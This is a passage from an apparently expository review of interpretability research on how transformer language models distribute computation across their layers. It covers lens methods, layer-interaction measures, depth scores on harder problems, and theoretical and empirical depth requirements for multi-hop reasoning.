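To check whether common tokens had dominated the lens's training, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with the weight on "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent early prediction. That makes a simple training bias unlikely, but it doesn't show that early layers actively produce "the" as a candidate prediction. The ordinary logit lens gives mostly rare tokens at the same layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode early states.

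The rest of their evidence concerns the layer at which the final answer first becomes the top-ranked prediction. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, this happens at about layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalls a fact whose answer is three tokens long, the first token becomes top-ranked at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are in the text, as "City" is after "New York".

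Models answer multiple-choice questions in two phases. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rise to the top of the ranking, and the later layers then choose among them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this without a lens by causal patching. They copied the vector at the answer position from a prompt about a sentence's sentiment, where the options are "positive" and "negative", into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer after the transition between phases. Although later layers could still attend to the MMLU question, the patched vector already determined what kind of answer the model would give.

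Like Csordás and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues find that an early stage gathers information and a later one settles the next token. The two groups differ on how much the later stage decides. Choosing between A and C is more than a small adjustment, because it determines whether the answer is right. If nouns typically become the top prediction only around layer 20 of 32, many predictions are still unsettled well past the middle layer. The groups also differ on whether the depth a model uses varies with its input, though Gupta and colleagues compare single tokens and Csordás and colleagues compare whole problems.

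None of these lens results shows that one layer builds on another, because independent contributions from separate layers could also add up to make "Austin" the top prediction at layer 20.

### What layers compute only together

Skipping layers one at a time cannot isolate a computation that requires several layers together. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate such computations by running every combination of the layers in a small group.

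Take two layers that read a stream h, and let g₁ and g₂ be the functions that give their contributions. There are four ways to run them:

F(none) = h

F(first) = h + g₁(h)

F(second) = h + g₂(h)

F(both) = h + g₁(h) + g₂(h + g₁(h))

To find the part that needs both layers, start with F(both) and subtract what each layer produces alone. This subtracts the original input twice, so add it back once:

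U = F(both) − F(first) − F(second) + F(none)

After substituting the four expressions, h and g₁(h) cancel, leaving

U = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

U measures how much the first layer changes the second layer's contribution. It is zero if the second layer adds the same vector whether or not the first has run.

For example, let h be the number 1, let the first layer always add 1, and let the second add the square of its input. When both layers run, the first raises the stream to 2 and the second adds 4, for a total of 6. The first layer alone gives 2, the second alone gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the untouched input is 1. So U = 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. The shorter formula also gives 3, because the second layer adds 4 after the first and 1 without it.

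For three layers, start with the result of all three, subtract the results of the three possible pairs, add the results of the three single layers and subtract the input. For any group T, the formula is

U(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F(S)

where S runs over every subset of T, including the empty one and T itself, and |S| is the number of layers in S. F(S) is the result of running only the layers in S, in their usual order. Everything that a smaller group can explain cancels. Game theorists use the same formula to find what a coalition of players gains beyond the gains of the smaller groups within it.

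The number of layers in T is the order of the interaction. Kim and Lim divide the length of U by the length of what the last layer in the group adds when all the other layers are present, which gives 3/4 in the example. For two neighbouring layers, this is the ratio Csordás and colleagues use for the effect of skipping a layer, except that Kim and Lim average it instead of taking the maximum.

They measured groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven models with published checkpoints from different stages of training. The table gives the average ratio at the first and last checkpoints for three of the models.

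| Interaction order | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-1B | Amber-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.04 → 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 0.07 → 1.08 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The first Pythia checkpoint has random weights, while the first OLMo and Amber checkpoints were saved after training had begun. The ratio rose in all 35 combinations of model and order. In Pythia-1.4B, the rise began only after about 2 billion tokens of training, so the model learned it, and not just any change in the weights would produce it.

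Almost any layer's output depends on its input, so a value above zero does not by itself show composition. An untrained Pythia-6.9B already scores 0.30 at order 2. Even layers that each added half of what they read would score 1/3 at order 2, 1/9 at order 3 and 1/27 at order 4, much like the untrained model. The informative part is how much the ratio rises during training, and at order 2 it less than doubles in Pythia-6.9B.

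The much larger increases at high orders are harder to interpret. At order 6, U combines 32 versions of the last layer's output, half of them with a minus sign. Most of these versions come from inputs that the layer never received in training, because up to five earlier layers are missing. If the 32 outputs were unrelated, U would be nearly six times as long as a typical output. A ratio of 1.40 could therefore partly reflect erratic outputs on unfamiliar inputs, rather than a computation in six steps. Kim and Lim list these artificial states among the limitations of their method, and they warn against reading the ratio as a share of the layer's output.

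Their second experiment tests whether the joint part affects predictions. They compute U for a group of layers, subtract it from the stream just above the group and let the rest of the model run. As a control, they subtract a random vector of the same length there instead. Deleting U increased perplexity more than the control did in all 35 combinations. At order 3 in Pythia-6.9B, deleting U multiplied perplexity by 809, while the control multiplied it by 2. The two factors were sometimes closer, at 1,253 and 898 for order 6 in the same model, and 1.1 and 1.04 for order 4 in Amber-7B.

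At order 2, subtracting U leaves h + g₁(h) + g₂(h), which is what the two layers would produce if they ran in parallel on the same input. In Pythia-6.9B, this multiplied perplexity by 6.6, compared with 3.0 for the random vector. This is evidence against pure ensemble averaging throughout the model, because if all neighbouring layers were making independent estimates of the same thing, running them in parallel would barely raise perplexity.

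The damage Kim and Lim report is surprising, though, because Lad and colleagues could swap most adjacent layers in Pythia models with little loss of accuracy. Swaps involving the first layer were an exception. Kim and Lim report only one average for each model and order, so a few very sensitive groups near the bottom of the stack could account for most of the damage.

The control is also lenient. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector has little overlap with the directions that later layers use. U consists of differences between layer outputs, so it probably lies along those directions. A stricter control would remove a piece of the layer's ordinary contribution of the same length.

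### Whether the two findings conflict

Csordás and colleagues found late layers that hardly depend on one another, while Kim and Lim found layers that increasingly compute together. These results may not conflict, because Kim and Lim's main figures are averages over the whole stack and cannot show a difference between its halves. Kim and Lim also used models with at most 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and text from Wikipedia rather than mathematics problems. A group of six adjacent layers would also cover less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 70B.

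Where Kim and Lim do break their results down by depth, they mostly agree with the skipping experiments. In Pythia-410M, the strongest interactions at every order from 3 to 6 gather in a band in the lower part of the model, just above the first few layers. They also identified the blocks with the strongest and weakest interactions in each model, removed them and measured perplexity again. These are the results for blocks of four layers:

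| Model and number of layers | Full model's perplexity | Strongest block removed | Weakest block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, 24 layers | 34.7 | 15,978 (layers 5–8) | 156 (layers 18–21) |
| Pythia-6.9B, 32 layers | 19.3 | 8,146 (layers 3–6) | 40 (layers 22–25) |
| OLMo-1B, 16 layers | 24.4 | 2,866 (layers 1–4) | 174 (layers 7–10) |
| Amber-7B, 32 layers | 11.0 | 45 (layers 27–30) | 41 (layers 3–6) |

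In six of the seven models, the strongest four-layer block is in the first half, but the strongest pair of layers is near the top in five of the seven. In the 32-layer Pythia-2.8B, for example, the strongest pair is layers 29 and 30. The result for pairs also has a parallel in Llama 3.1 70B, where the last few layers make larger contributions than those just below them, and a few of these last layers affect later tokens.

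Amber-7B is the exception, with its strongest block near the top and its weakest near the bottom. It also shows less joint computation than the other models at orders 3 to 6, and removing its strongest block does only slightly more damage than removing its weakest. Amber is the closest in design to Meta's Llama models of those in the study, so a difference between the Pythia and Llama designs does not readily explain why it differs from the others.

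Results from Amber also show that the similarity of layers' states, which many pruning methods use to judge dependence, can be misleading. In all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar residual streams tend to interact less, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. But when Kim and Lim removed the two adjacent layers of Amber that looked safest by this measure, perplexity rose to 55.7, compared with 26.9 when they removed the pair that looked riskiest.

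The two studies are therefore compatible for most models. Layers in the lower half depend on one another, and those in the upper half mostly do not, except near the very top. The dependence in the lower half could reflect either composition or procedural assembly, since both require it. For example, six layers that work only in sequence could be combining six results or following one smooth path in six steps. Kim and Lim leave open whether joint computation makes models more capable or is simply a by-product of learning tasks that need several steps.

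Protein language models also concentrate useful work in part of the stack. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the skipping test on 26 of these models from seven families, some of which learn by filling in masked amino acids instead of predicting the next one. Late layers usually had little effect on later computation, and the contrast with earlier layers generally grew with model size, though not in ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts family. In ESM3, which takes both the sequence and the three-dimensional structure of a protein as input, the early layers had the weakest effects. The first 60% of its layers represent the two kinds of input in much the same way, so Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly align the inputs and that the later layers perform most of the task itself.

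## Whether harder problems use more layers

The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B have little effect on one another's computation on school mathematics, but they might still matter for harder problems. If deeper models compose more computation, they should, since each step has to happen in a later layer than the step whose result it needs. To work out (4 + 9) × 3 − 5 in one forward pass, a model needs the sum before it can multiply and the product before it can subtract, so it should keep using numbers that enter the calculation late until later layers. A chain of twice as many steps should take more layers, though not necessarily twice as many, since a model may do some steps in parallel.

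Curth and colleagues use the term "adaptive depth use" to describe a model relying on more layers as tasks get harder. If models do this, measurements on ordinary text or easy problems could make the upper layers look more wasteful than they are.

### Erasing one token at a time

Csordás and colleagues first test individual prompts with a method they call residual erasure. They replace the vector at one token position, after one layer, with an uninformative average of the residual stream at that layer, taken over many tokens of GSM8K problems. They then run the remaining layers and record the largest change in the output probabilities at any answer token. Repeating this for every layer and position shows how late in the network the information stored at each token still affects the output.

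If a model solves (4 + 9) × 3 − 5 by composing steps across its layers, erasing the vector at "4" should not affect the answer once the model has computed the sum, but erasing the vector at "5" should still change it several layers later. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, however, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem matter about equally until the middle of the model, and none of them matters much after that.

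A second method, integrated gradients, moves an input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value instead of deleting anything. It averages the output's derivative along the way and multiplies by the distance moved. For the product x × y, with baselines of 0 and actual values of x = 2 and y = 3, this credits x with 2 × 1.5 = 3 and y with 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to the full output of 6. Csordás and colleagues use it to measure how much each layer and token position contributes to the answer. On arithmetic, its results agree with those of residual erasure. On a question that requires combining two facts, the results of both methods are less clear, but neither shows the second half of the model using the question's tokens much. The Qwen 3 models use these tokens until later layers than the Llama models do, but again the layer at which a token stops being used does not depend on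 its place in the calculation.

These tests could miss step-by-step computation at the last position. A model could copy all the numbers there by the middle layers and then do the steps in successive layers. Erasing the original positions would then stop mattering at the same layer for every number, which is what Csordás and colleagues observed. Their skipping tests make this unlikely for Llama 3.1 70B, because its upper layers hardly depend on one another even at the current token. It is more plausible for Qwen 3 32B, where much of the combining happens past the halfway point.

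### The depth score

A handful of prompts cannot establish a general pattern, so Csordás and colleagues devised a number that they could compute for whole groups of problems. They repeat their test of what a layer leaves for later tokens, this time skipping each layer up to several points within the answer. Averaging the largest effects of layer l on each of the higher layers gives its overall effect, e_l. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by these effects:

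d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

Suppose a model has three layers, and skipping layer 1 has an effect of 0.6 and skipping layer 2 an effect of 0.2. The effect of layer 3 is always 0, because no layer above it can read what it wrote at earlier tokens. The score is

d = (1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0) / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0) = 1.25

If harder problems raised the effect of layer 2 to 0.6, the score would rise to (0.6 + 1.2) / 1.2 = 1.5. If harder problems doubled the effects of both layers instead, the score would stay at 1.25.

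Csordás and colleagues computed the score on two datasets, with 20 random examples at each level of difficulty. MATH contains competition problems in five difficulty levels, which they treat as a rough indicator of how deep a computation each problem needs. MQuAKE contains questions that require chaining a known number of facts, for example to find the capital of the country where a certain author was born. If harder problems used later layers, the score should rise with the MATH level and with the number of facts chained.

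The score was flat on both datasets in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B. A version of the score based on changes in the output probabilities, rather than in the layers' contributions, gave the same result. In the abstract of the conference version, which adds OLMo 2, the researchers report that they were "unable to find evidence" that models use more depth to combine intermediate results. The data support this cautious wording better than the conclusion in the earlier preprint's discussion that models do not break problems into parts at all, but process everything with a fixed circuit.

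One reason is that the score describes where the work is centred, not how many layers take part. An easy problem that uses layers 10 to 20 evenly and a hard one that uses layers 5 to 25 evenly would both score 15. Another is that skipping stops at points within the answer, so the score leaves out the forward pass that chooses the answer's first token. This hardly matters on MATH, where solutions are long. On MQuAKE, where the answer is usually a short name, a model that combines several facts has to do so mostly in that first pass, because predicting "York" after "New", for example, requires little reasoning.

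### Qwen 2.5 at four sizes

Hu and colleagues looked for the same effect in a wider set of models. They used Qwen 2.5 at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At each size, they tested a base model, a model trained to follow instructions, and a model trained on long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. They used HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 as tasks of increasing difficulty. AIME24 is a set of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students.

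They measure effective depth with the three thresholds introduced earlier, which are based on cosine similarity, KL divergence and the overlap of the top five tokens. To compare models with different numbers of layers, they add 1 to the layer number and divide by the total number of layers. They call the result the effective depth ratio.

For Qwen 2.5 32B on GSM8K, the ratio is 0.73 by cosine similarity, 0.91 by KL divergence and 0.94 by token overlap. A claim that a model "uses 73% of its layers" therefore means little without the metric. The table gives the ratios for the four base models, and each cell lists HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 in that order.

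| Base model | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 28 layers | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.75, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 |
| 7B, 28 layers | 0.61, 0.43, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 |
| 14B, 48 layers | 0.58, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
| 32B, 64 layers | 0.69, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays largely the same across tasks. The token overlap results support this conclusion, but the other two measures support it less clearly. By cosine similarity, seven of the twelve models have a later threshold on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, by one to four layers, and none has an earlier one. By KL divergence, the threshold on AIME24 is later in all the 1.5B and 14B models, the same in the 7B models and earlier in the 32B models.

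The comparison between GSM8K and AIME24 doesn't support the idea that models use more layers for harder problems. AIME problems are much harder than school word problems, yet the cosine threshold moves later in three models, moves earlier in four and stays the same in five. The cosine figures do differ in a consistent direction between HellaSwag and the other two benchmarks, but this may simply reflect the difference between everyday prose and mathematics.

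The unstable KL result mentioned earlier is from the 1.5B model trained on chains of thought. Its ratio is 0.07 on GSM8K, compared with 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on AIME24. Presumably the divergence was so high at the first layer that the next layer's fell below half of it. The cosine ratio of 0.43 for the 7B base model on GSM8K also looks unusually low, since it is 0.61 on both other tasks.

The ratio changes little across model sizes. It is 0.61 for the smallest base model and 0.73 for the largest by cosine similarity on GSM8K, and 0.82 and 0.91 by KL divergence. Larger models therefore pass each threshold at a later layer, but at roughly the same fraction of their depth. The skipping, erasure and gradient tests from Csordás and colleagues gave similar curves at every size. The models differ in more than size, however, because the 1.5B and 7B base models are specialised for mathematics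 and the two larger ones are general models. The two smaller models also have the same number of layers, so comparing them tests only the effect of width.

Long chains of thought make no clear difference either. On GSM8K, each reasoning model's overlap threshold is within one layer of its base model's. By cosine similarity, the reasoning model's threshold is at the same layer as the base model's for the 1.5B and 14B models, later for the 7B model (layer 16, against the base model's unusual 11) and earlier for the 32B model (42 against 46). The reasoning models solve harder problems, but probably by writing more text, which gives them more forward passes, rather than by doing more in each pass. All four learned from another model's written reasoning, so these results don't show whether reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts would change how it uses its layers.

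### Family stories with a known number of steps

Curth and colleagues designed their experiment to control how hard each problem is and where the model has to produce the answer. Their prompts are short stories about families from a generator called CLUTRR. In a two-hop story, Michael might have a son called John, who has a sister called Elizabeth. The prompt ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to supply "daughter". Longer stories chain up to ten relations and include no irrelevant facts. The answer is always one of 14 words, each a single token, so the model has to find it in the forward pass at the last token of the prompt, though it can prepare intermediate results at earlier positions.

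The study tested 29 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with 117 million to 14 billion parameters, on 100 stories for each number of hops. In every model, the logit lens starts to give high probability to words for family relations at some layer, typically around two thirds of the way up. The study then compared the layers at which the correct answer appears.

In most smaller models, accuracy stays low and begins to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In some of the largest, accuracy begins to rise several layers earlier for stories with few hops. Curth and colleagues report this for Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama 3.1 8B had a flat depth score in the tests by Csordás and colleagues, so the same model can appear to use more layers for harder problems by one measure and not by another.

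Having more layers cannot explain why these models differ from the rest. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, as many as the 1.5B model and fewer than the 3B model, which has 36. The larger models may differ because they can solve some of the stories, while a model that mostly guesses has no chain of steps to spread over its layers.

But an answer that emerges in a later layer need not have taken more steps. If a model is less confident in "daughter" on a long story, the word will overtake its rivals later, even if the model does the same kind of work on every story. The lens cannot separate these explanations because it is a correlational method, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. It shows what an intermediate state resembles but not how the model uses it.

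Curth and colleagues therefore also used causal patching. They start with a story that contains only brothers and sisters and change one relation, so that the model's prediction switches from, say, "brother" to "uncle". They then run the changed story but restore the original vector at one layer and one token position. Let D be the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of "brother" minus that of "uncle". The recovery score is

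recovery = (D patched − D changed) / (D original − D changed)

with negative values set to 0. If D is 3 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 1 after patching, recovery is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. High recovery at the changed word means that the model has yet to use the information there. High recovery at the last token means that the information has already arrived. The layers in between, where neither patch works well, are where the model moves and combines information across tokens.

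In longer stories, information generally leaves the changed word at earlier layers, and it also begins to reach the last token earlier. Curth and colleagues interpret this as using more layers for longer chains. But the extra layers are mostly early ones, because the combining starts sooner. This doesn't quite match composition, which predicts that later steps finish in later layers. An earlier start would lower a depth score or leave it unchanged, so a flat score does not rule one out.

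These stories are also easier than their hop counts suggest. The brother of a brother is usually another brother, so a chain of ten siblings may need hardly any more reasoning than a chain of two. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment with more varied relations. Information again left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the last token earlier. GPT-2 Large was an exception even on the sibling stories. In longer ones, information left the changed word no earlier and reached the last token later.

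There is therefore some evidence that pretrained models use more layers on harder problems, but it is limited. The lens shows this in only a few larger models. Patching shows an earlier start in most of the models tested, but some of those results come from stories where added hops do not add much difficulty.

### After training on the stories

Training on the task produced clearer effects. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, computing the loss only on the answer. They replaced the names with randomly ordered labels such as Person1 so that the models could not memorise who was related to whom. They updated all the weights in some models (full fine-tuning). For the others they used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to an existing model, and applied it only to the attention sublayers.

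Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of up to ten hops. They changed the use of depth in different ways:

| | LoRA on attention | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| When the lens shows the answer | At similar layers for all hop counts | Later for longer chains, especially in larger models |
| Combining information across tokens | More layers for longer chains | More layers for longer chains, and many more overall |
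| Stories of 11 to 15 hops | No loss of accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| General language ability | Mostly kept | Lost |

Full fine-tuning drastically reduced GPT-2 XL's language ability. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14.2 to more than 1,000, compared with 14.5 under LoRA. The small Pythia models lost language ability even under LoRA, and the smallest model's perplexity also exceeded 1,000 after training on stories of up to ten hops.

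A pretrained model's first layers join tokens into words and names, and LoRA leaves this stage in place. Patching shows that full fine-tuning removes it, and the model starts combining relations in the first layers. Fully fine-tuned models also compute partial relationships at the tokens in the middle of the story, before the final sentence reveals which two people matter. They tend to bring in the story's last relation first and its first relation last, so different parts of the chain occupy different layers.

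This is the best evidence that a transformer can learn to spread longer chains of steps over more layers. It also suggests why ordinary language models do so little of this. Their lower layers have to process every kind of text, and their upper layers have to produce a distribution over the whole vocabulary, which leaves only some of the layers for extra steps. Csordás and colleagues saw a much smaller change when they fine-tuned a Llama model on arithmetic.

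The failure on longer stories fits this picture, because a model that already uses its full depth for ten hops has no layers left for twelve. The LoRA models are harder to explain, since they handled 15 hops even though answers emerged in the lens at similar layers whatever the length. Shortcuts may have helped them. The generator builds families of only three generations, so longer stories must contain more sibling relations, most of which don't change the answer.

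### Averages, labels and sample sizes

Curth and colleagues think Hu and colleagues missed such differences because their difficulty levels were too loose and their metrics averaged over many tokens.

The criticism of averaging is strong because tokens differ widely in how late the model settles on them. Using the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that one-token answers to factual prompts reach the top of the ranking at about layer 15, the first token of longer answers at about layer 25, and determiners at about layer 5. If a written solution has 100 tokens, ten of which require real calculation, a harder problem that delays those ten by five layers each would move the average by only half a layer.

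In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to each token of a response from the reasoning model GPT-OSS 120B. The predictions for words such as "and" and "is" often settled in relatively shallow layers, while those for tokens after a plus or equals sign settled in later ones. The prediction for the answer, "13", settled late at first and then earlier each time the model repeated it. Because the token was the same, the difference suggests that producing it the first time required computation that repeating it did not.

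Chen and colleagues then measure the share of tokens that settle only in about the last 15% of the layers. Responses with a larger share tended to be correct more often, with an average correlation of 0.69 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Each correlation comes from just five groups of responses, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The correlations also do not show that harder problems use more layers. Models get hard problems wrong more often, so if difficulty alone produced late-settling tokens, responses with more of them would tend to be less accurate.

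Averaging over tokens is more of a problem for Hu and colleagues than for Csordás and colleagues, whose depth score starts from the largest effect at any token. But using the maximum could hide an effect of difficulty, because even an easy solution may contain one token that depends on the late layers as much as any token in a hard solution.

MATH levels and competition names indicate how hard a problem is for people, often because it takes an unusual idea. But a written solution divides even a hard problem into small steps, so predicting the next token of an AIME solution may take no longer a chain of reasoning than predicting the next token of a school exercise. If so, layer use on such text would not increase with difficulty even if deeper models do compose more computation.

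The way questions are labeled by difficulty can even create a trend. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) examines which questions a model can solve only if some of its layers run more than once. One experiment pooled GSM8K and MATH questions and sorted them into difficulty levels by how often models failed them. The easiest level was 92% GSM8K and the hardest 5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of solvable questions that needed repeated layers fell as difficulty rose, partly because GSM8K questions needed repetition more often than MATH questions at the same level. On a separate set of only MATH questions, the share stayed about flat.

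The number of hops is known on MQuAKE, so loose labels can't explain the flat result there. The missing first token and the small sample are more likely causes. A rough calculation shows how small the expected change could be. If the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model each have an effect of 0.5 and the rest have none, the depth score is 20.5. If an additional hop raises the effect of layers 37 to 40 by 0.2 each, the score rises only to 21.2. If hard problems instead raised the effect of layers 41 to 60 to 0.5 each, the score would rise to 30.5.

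An experiment on chess helps estimate which of these changes 20 examples could detect. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer model that predicts the moves of human players and takes the player's rating as an input. Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured how much this changed the score of a fork, a move after which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Litman then computed the average layer weighted by these changes, using the same formula as the depth score. As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, the average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, depending on the piece. With 238 to 368 positions per piece, the margin of error was about 0.03 to 0.04 layers.

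With 20 positions, the margin of error would have been about 0.12 to 0.14 layers. Scaled from 8 layers to 80, that is more than one layer, so a shift of 0.7 layers would be too small to detect. The real margin in the language-model tests is probably wider, because Litman compared each position with itself at different ratings, while Csordás and colleagues compared different problems. Twenty examples per level are therefore enough to make it unlikely that hard problems bring a large, idle part of the model into use, but too few to rule out a few extra layers of work for each hop.

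Maia-3's weights stayed the same throughout, so a transformer can shift work to later layers in response to its input alone. But the player's rating caused this shift. The puzzle's difficulty did not predict the size of the shift, which was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves. Litman did not test whether longer checkmates use later layers at a fixed rating, which would be closer to the experiments on language models.

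The samples in the study by Curth and colleagues are larger but still modest. With 100 stories per hop count, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and two such accuracies have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These samples are large enough to show a delay of several layers where accuracy rises steeply, but too small to order neighbouring hop counts. The patching results use at most 30 stories per setting, and fewer where changing a relation seldom changed the prediction. They include only stories where the prediction changed, whether or not it was correct, so some of them show how information moves through the model when it gets the relationship wrong.

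Curth and colleagues also tried the coarser measures on their own stories, which is the most direct test of their criticism. They recorded the relative size of each layer's contribution and its cosine similarity to the residual stream, both at the last token and averaged over the prompt. In the fine-tuned models, the similarity was markedly lower for longer chains in almost every case, a sign that the layers were adding more new information. In the pretrained models, the differences were small and inconsistent, and where the similarity differed, it was usually lower for shorter chains. The coarse measures can therefore detect adaptive depth use when it is strong. Because they found little of it in the pretrained models, there is some evidence that the effect there is weak, even on a task with exact hop counts and one-token answers.

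## How many layers a multi-hop question needs

A flat depth score is evidence against composition only if longer chains of facts need noticeably more layers. Longer chains do need more layers, but how many more depends on how the model combines the links and where it finds them.

### Two ways to follow a chain

Suppose a prompt lists eight links in reverse order, starting with "H leads to I" and "G leads to H" and ending with "A leads to B". The model has to follow all eight links from A to reach the answer, I. Each link has to come after the one that continues it because attention reads only earlier tokens. For simplicity, assume that each link is a single token and each layer performs one lookup per token.

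If the model follows the links one at a time, only the vector at the last token, A, has to change. That vector starts out holding B. In layer 1 the model looks up B's token and replaces B with C, in layer 2 it replaces C with D, and in layer 7 it reaches I. A chain of k links therefore takes k − 1 layers.

Alternatively, the model can perform a lookup at every token in every layer. At each token, it finds the token for the letter held there and copies the letter that this other token held after the previous layer:

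| Token | At the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | I | I | I | I |
| G | H | I | I | I |
| F | G | H | I | I |
| E | F | G | I | I |
| D | E | F | H | I |
| C | D | E | G | I |
| B | C | D | F | I |
| A | B | C | E | I |

After layer 1, A's token holds C, two links away, and C's token holds E. Layer 2 can therefore move A's token from C directly to E, and layer 3 can move it from E to I. The distance doubles with each layer, so a chain of k links needs log₂ k layers, rounded up. For example, 16 links need four layers, and 1,000 links need ten.

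Only seven lookups in the table affect the answer: those at A, C, E and G in layer 1, at A and E in layer 2, and at A in layer 3. Following the links one at a time also takes seven lookups. Pairing saves layers by doing several lookups at once, but the tokens on the path from A aren't known in advance, so the model has to extend the links from every token.

### Proofs, and small models that match them

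Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that transformers can make this saving. Their task applies the induction head's rule several times in a row. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last token is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". The closest "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

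For k hops, they construct a transformer with

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers

where the brackets mean rounding down. A single hop takes two layers, as an ordinary induction head does, and eight hops take five. The model needs only one attention head per layer, and its width does not grow with k. However, the proof lets each layer apply any function at all to the vector at a single token. It therefore counts the rounds of communication between tokens and treats all other work as free.

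Sanford and colleagues also show that no method is likely to do much better. This result depends on the conjecture that when computers share a large problem and each stores only a small part of it, they need about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N points from two rings of half the size. If the conjecture holds, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k, unless the model's width or number of heads grows nearly as fast as the chain.

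They then trained small models on strings of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts. The models' attention patterns also resembled the construction in the proof.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove similar results for two broader problems. One is to track a state with a fixed number of possible values through a sequence of n changes, such as the order of five cups as someone shuffles them. (In formal terms, this is recognising a regular language.) Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so a model can combine neighbouring ones in pairs. The other problem is to decide whether any path connects two points in a network of n points. With ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up, the constructions need

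4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for tracking a state

2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for finding a path

By these formulas, a 32-layer transformer can track a state over 64 tokens, and an 80-layer one can do so over 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 tokens, calculated without the rounding. For networks, the limits are 128 points with 32 layers and about 2.1 billion with 80.

These numbers describe what a model could do with some choice of weights, which training might not find. The proofs assume that attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens and that each layer can choose which entries of the residual stream to normalise. The path-finding construction also needs some heads that can attend to later tokens, and n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, which is more than two million for 128 points.

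Merrill and Sabharwal tested the state-tracking result on transformers with 6 to 24 layers, which they trained on 100 million sequences of shuffles. They recorded the longest sequence, n, at which the best model of each depth was still at least 95% accurate. The results fit a straight line in log n:

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

On this line, a model with 6 layers handles about 23 shuffles and one with 24 layers handles about 310. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model added only about seven shuffles. More layers clearly let a model compose more computation here, although these models learned only this task.

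### Training models to recall and combine facts

In the tasks above, the prompt contains every link. To answer a question like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", a model usually has to recall the links from its weights. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, using invented people and relations. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on every individual fact and a sample of questions with two, three or four hops, then tested them on held-out questions. The models had to answer immediately with a single name.

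The small dataset had 250 people and 10 relations, and the large one had 500 people and 20 relations. The table shows the smallest number of training questions, of those tried, that gave at least 80% accuracy.

| Dataset | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Large | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

With a million four-hop questions from the large dataset, accuracy was only 6.3%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of hops, though they tested only three chain lengths. The number of possible questions grows even faster, by a factor of 20 per hop in the large dataset, so the required share of possible questions fell from half at two hops to an eighth at four hops.

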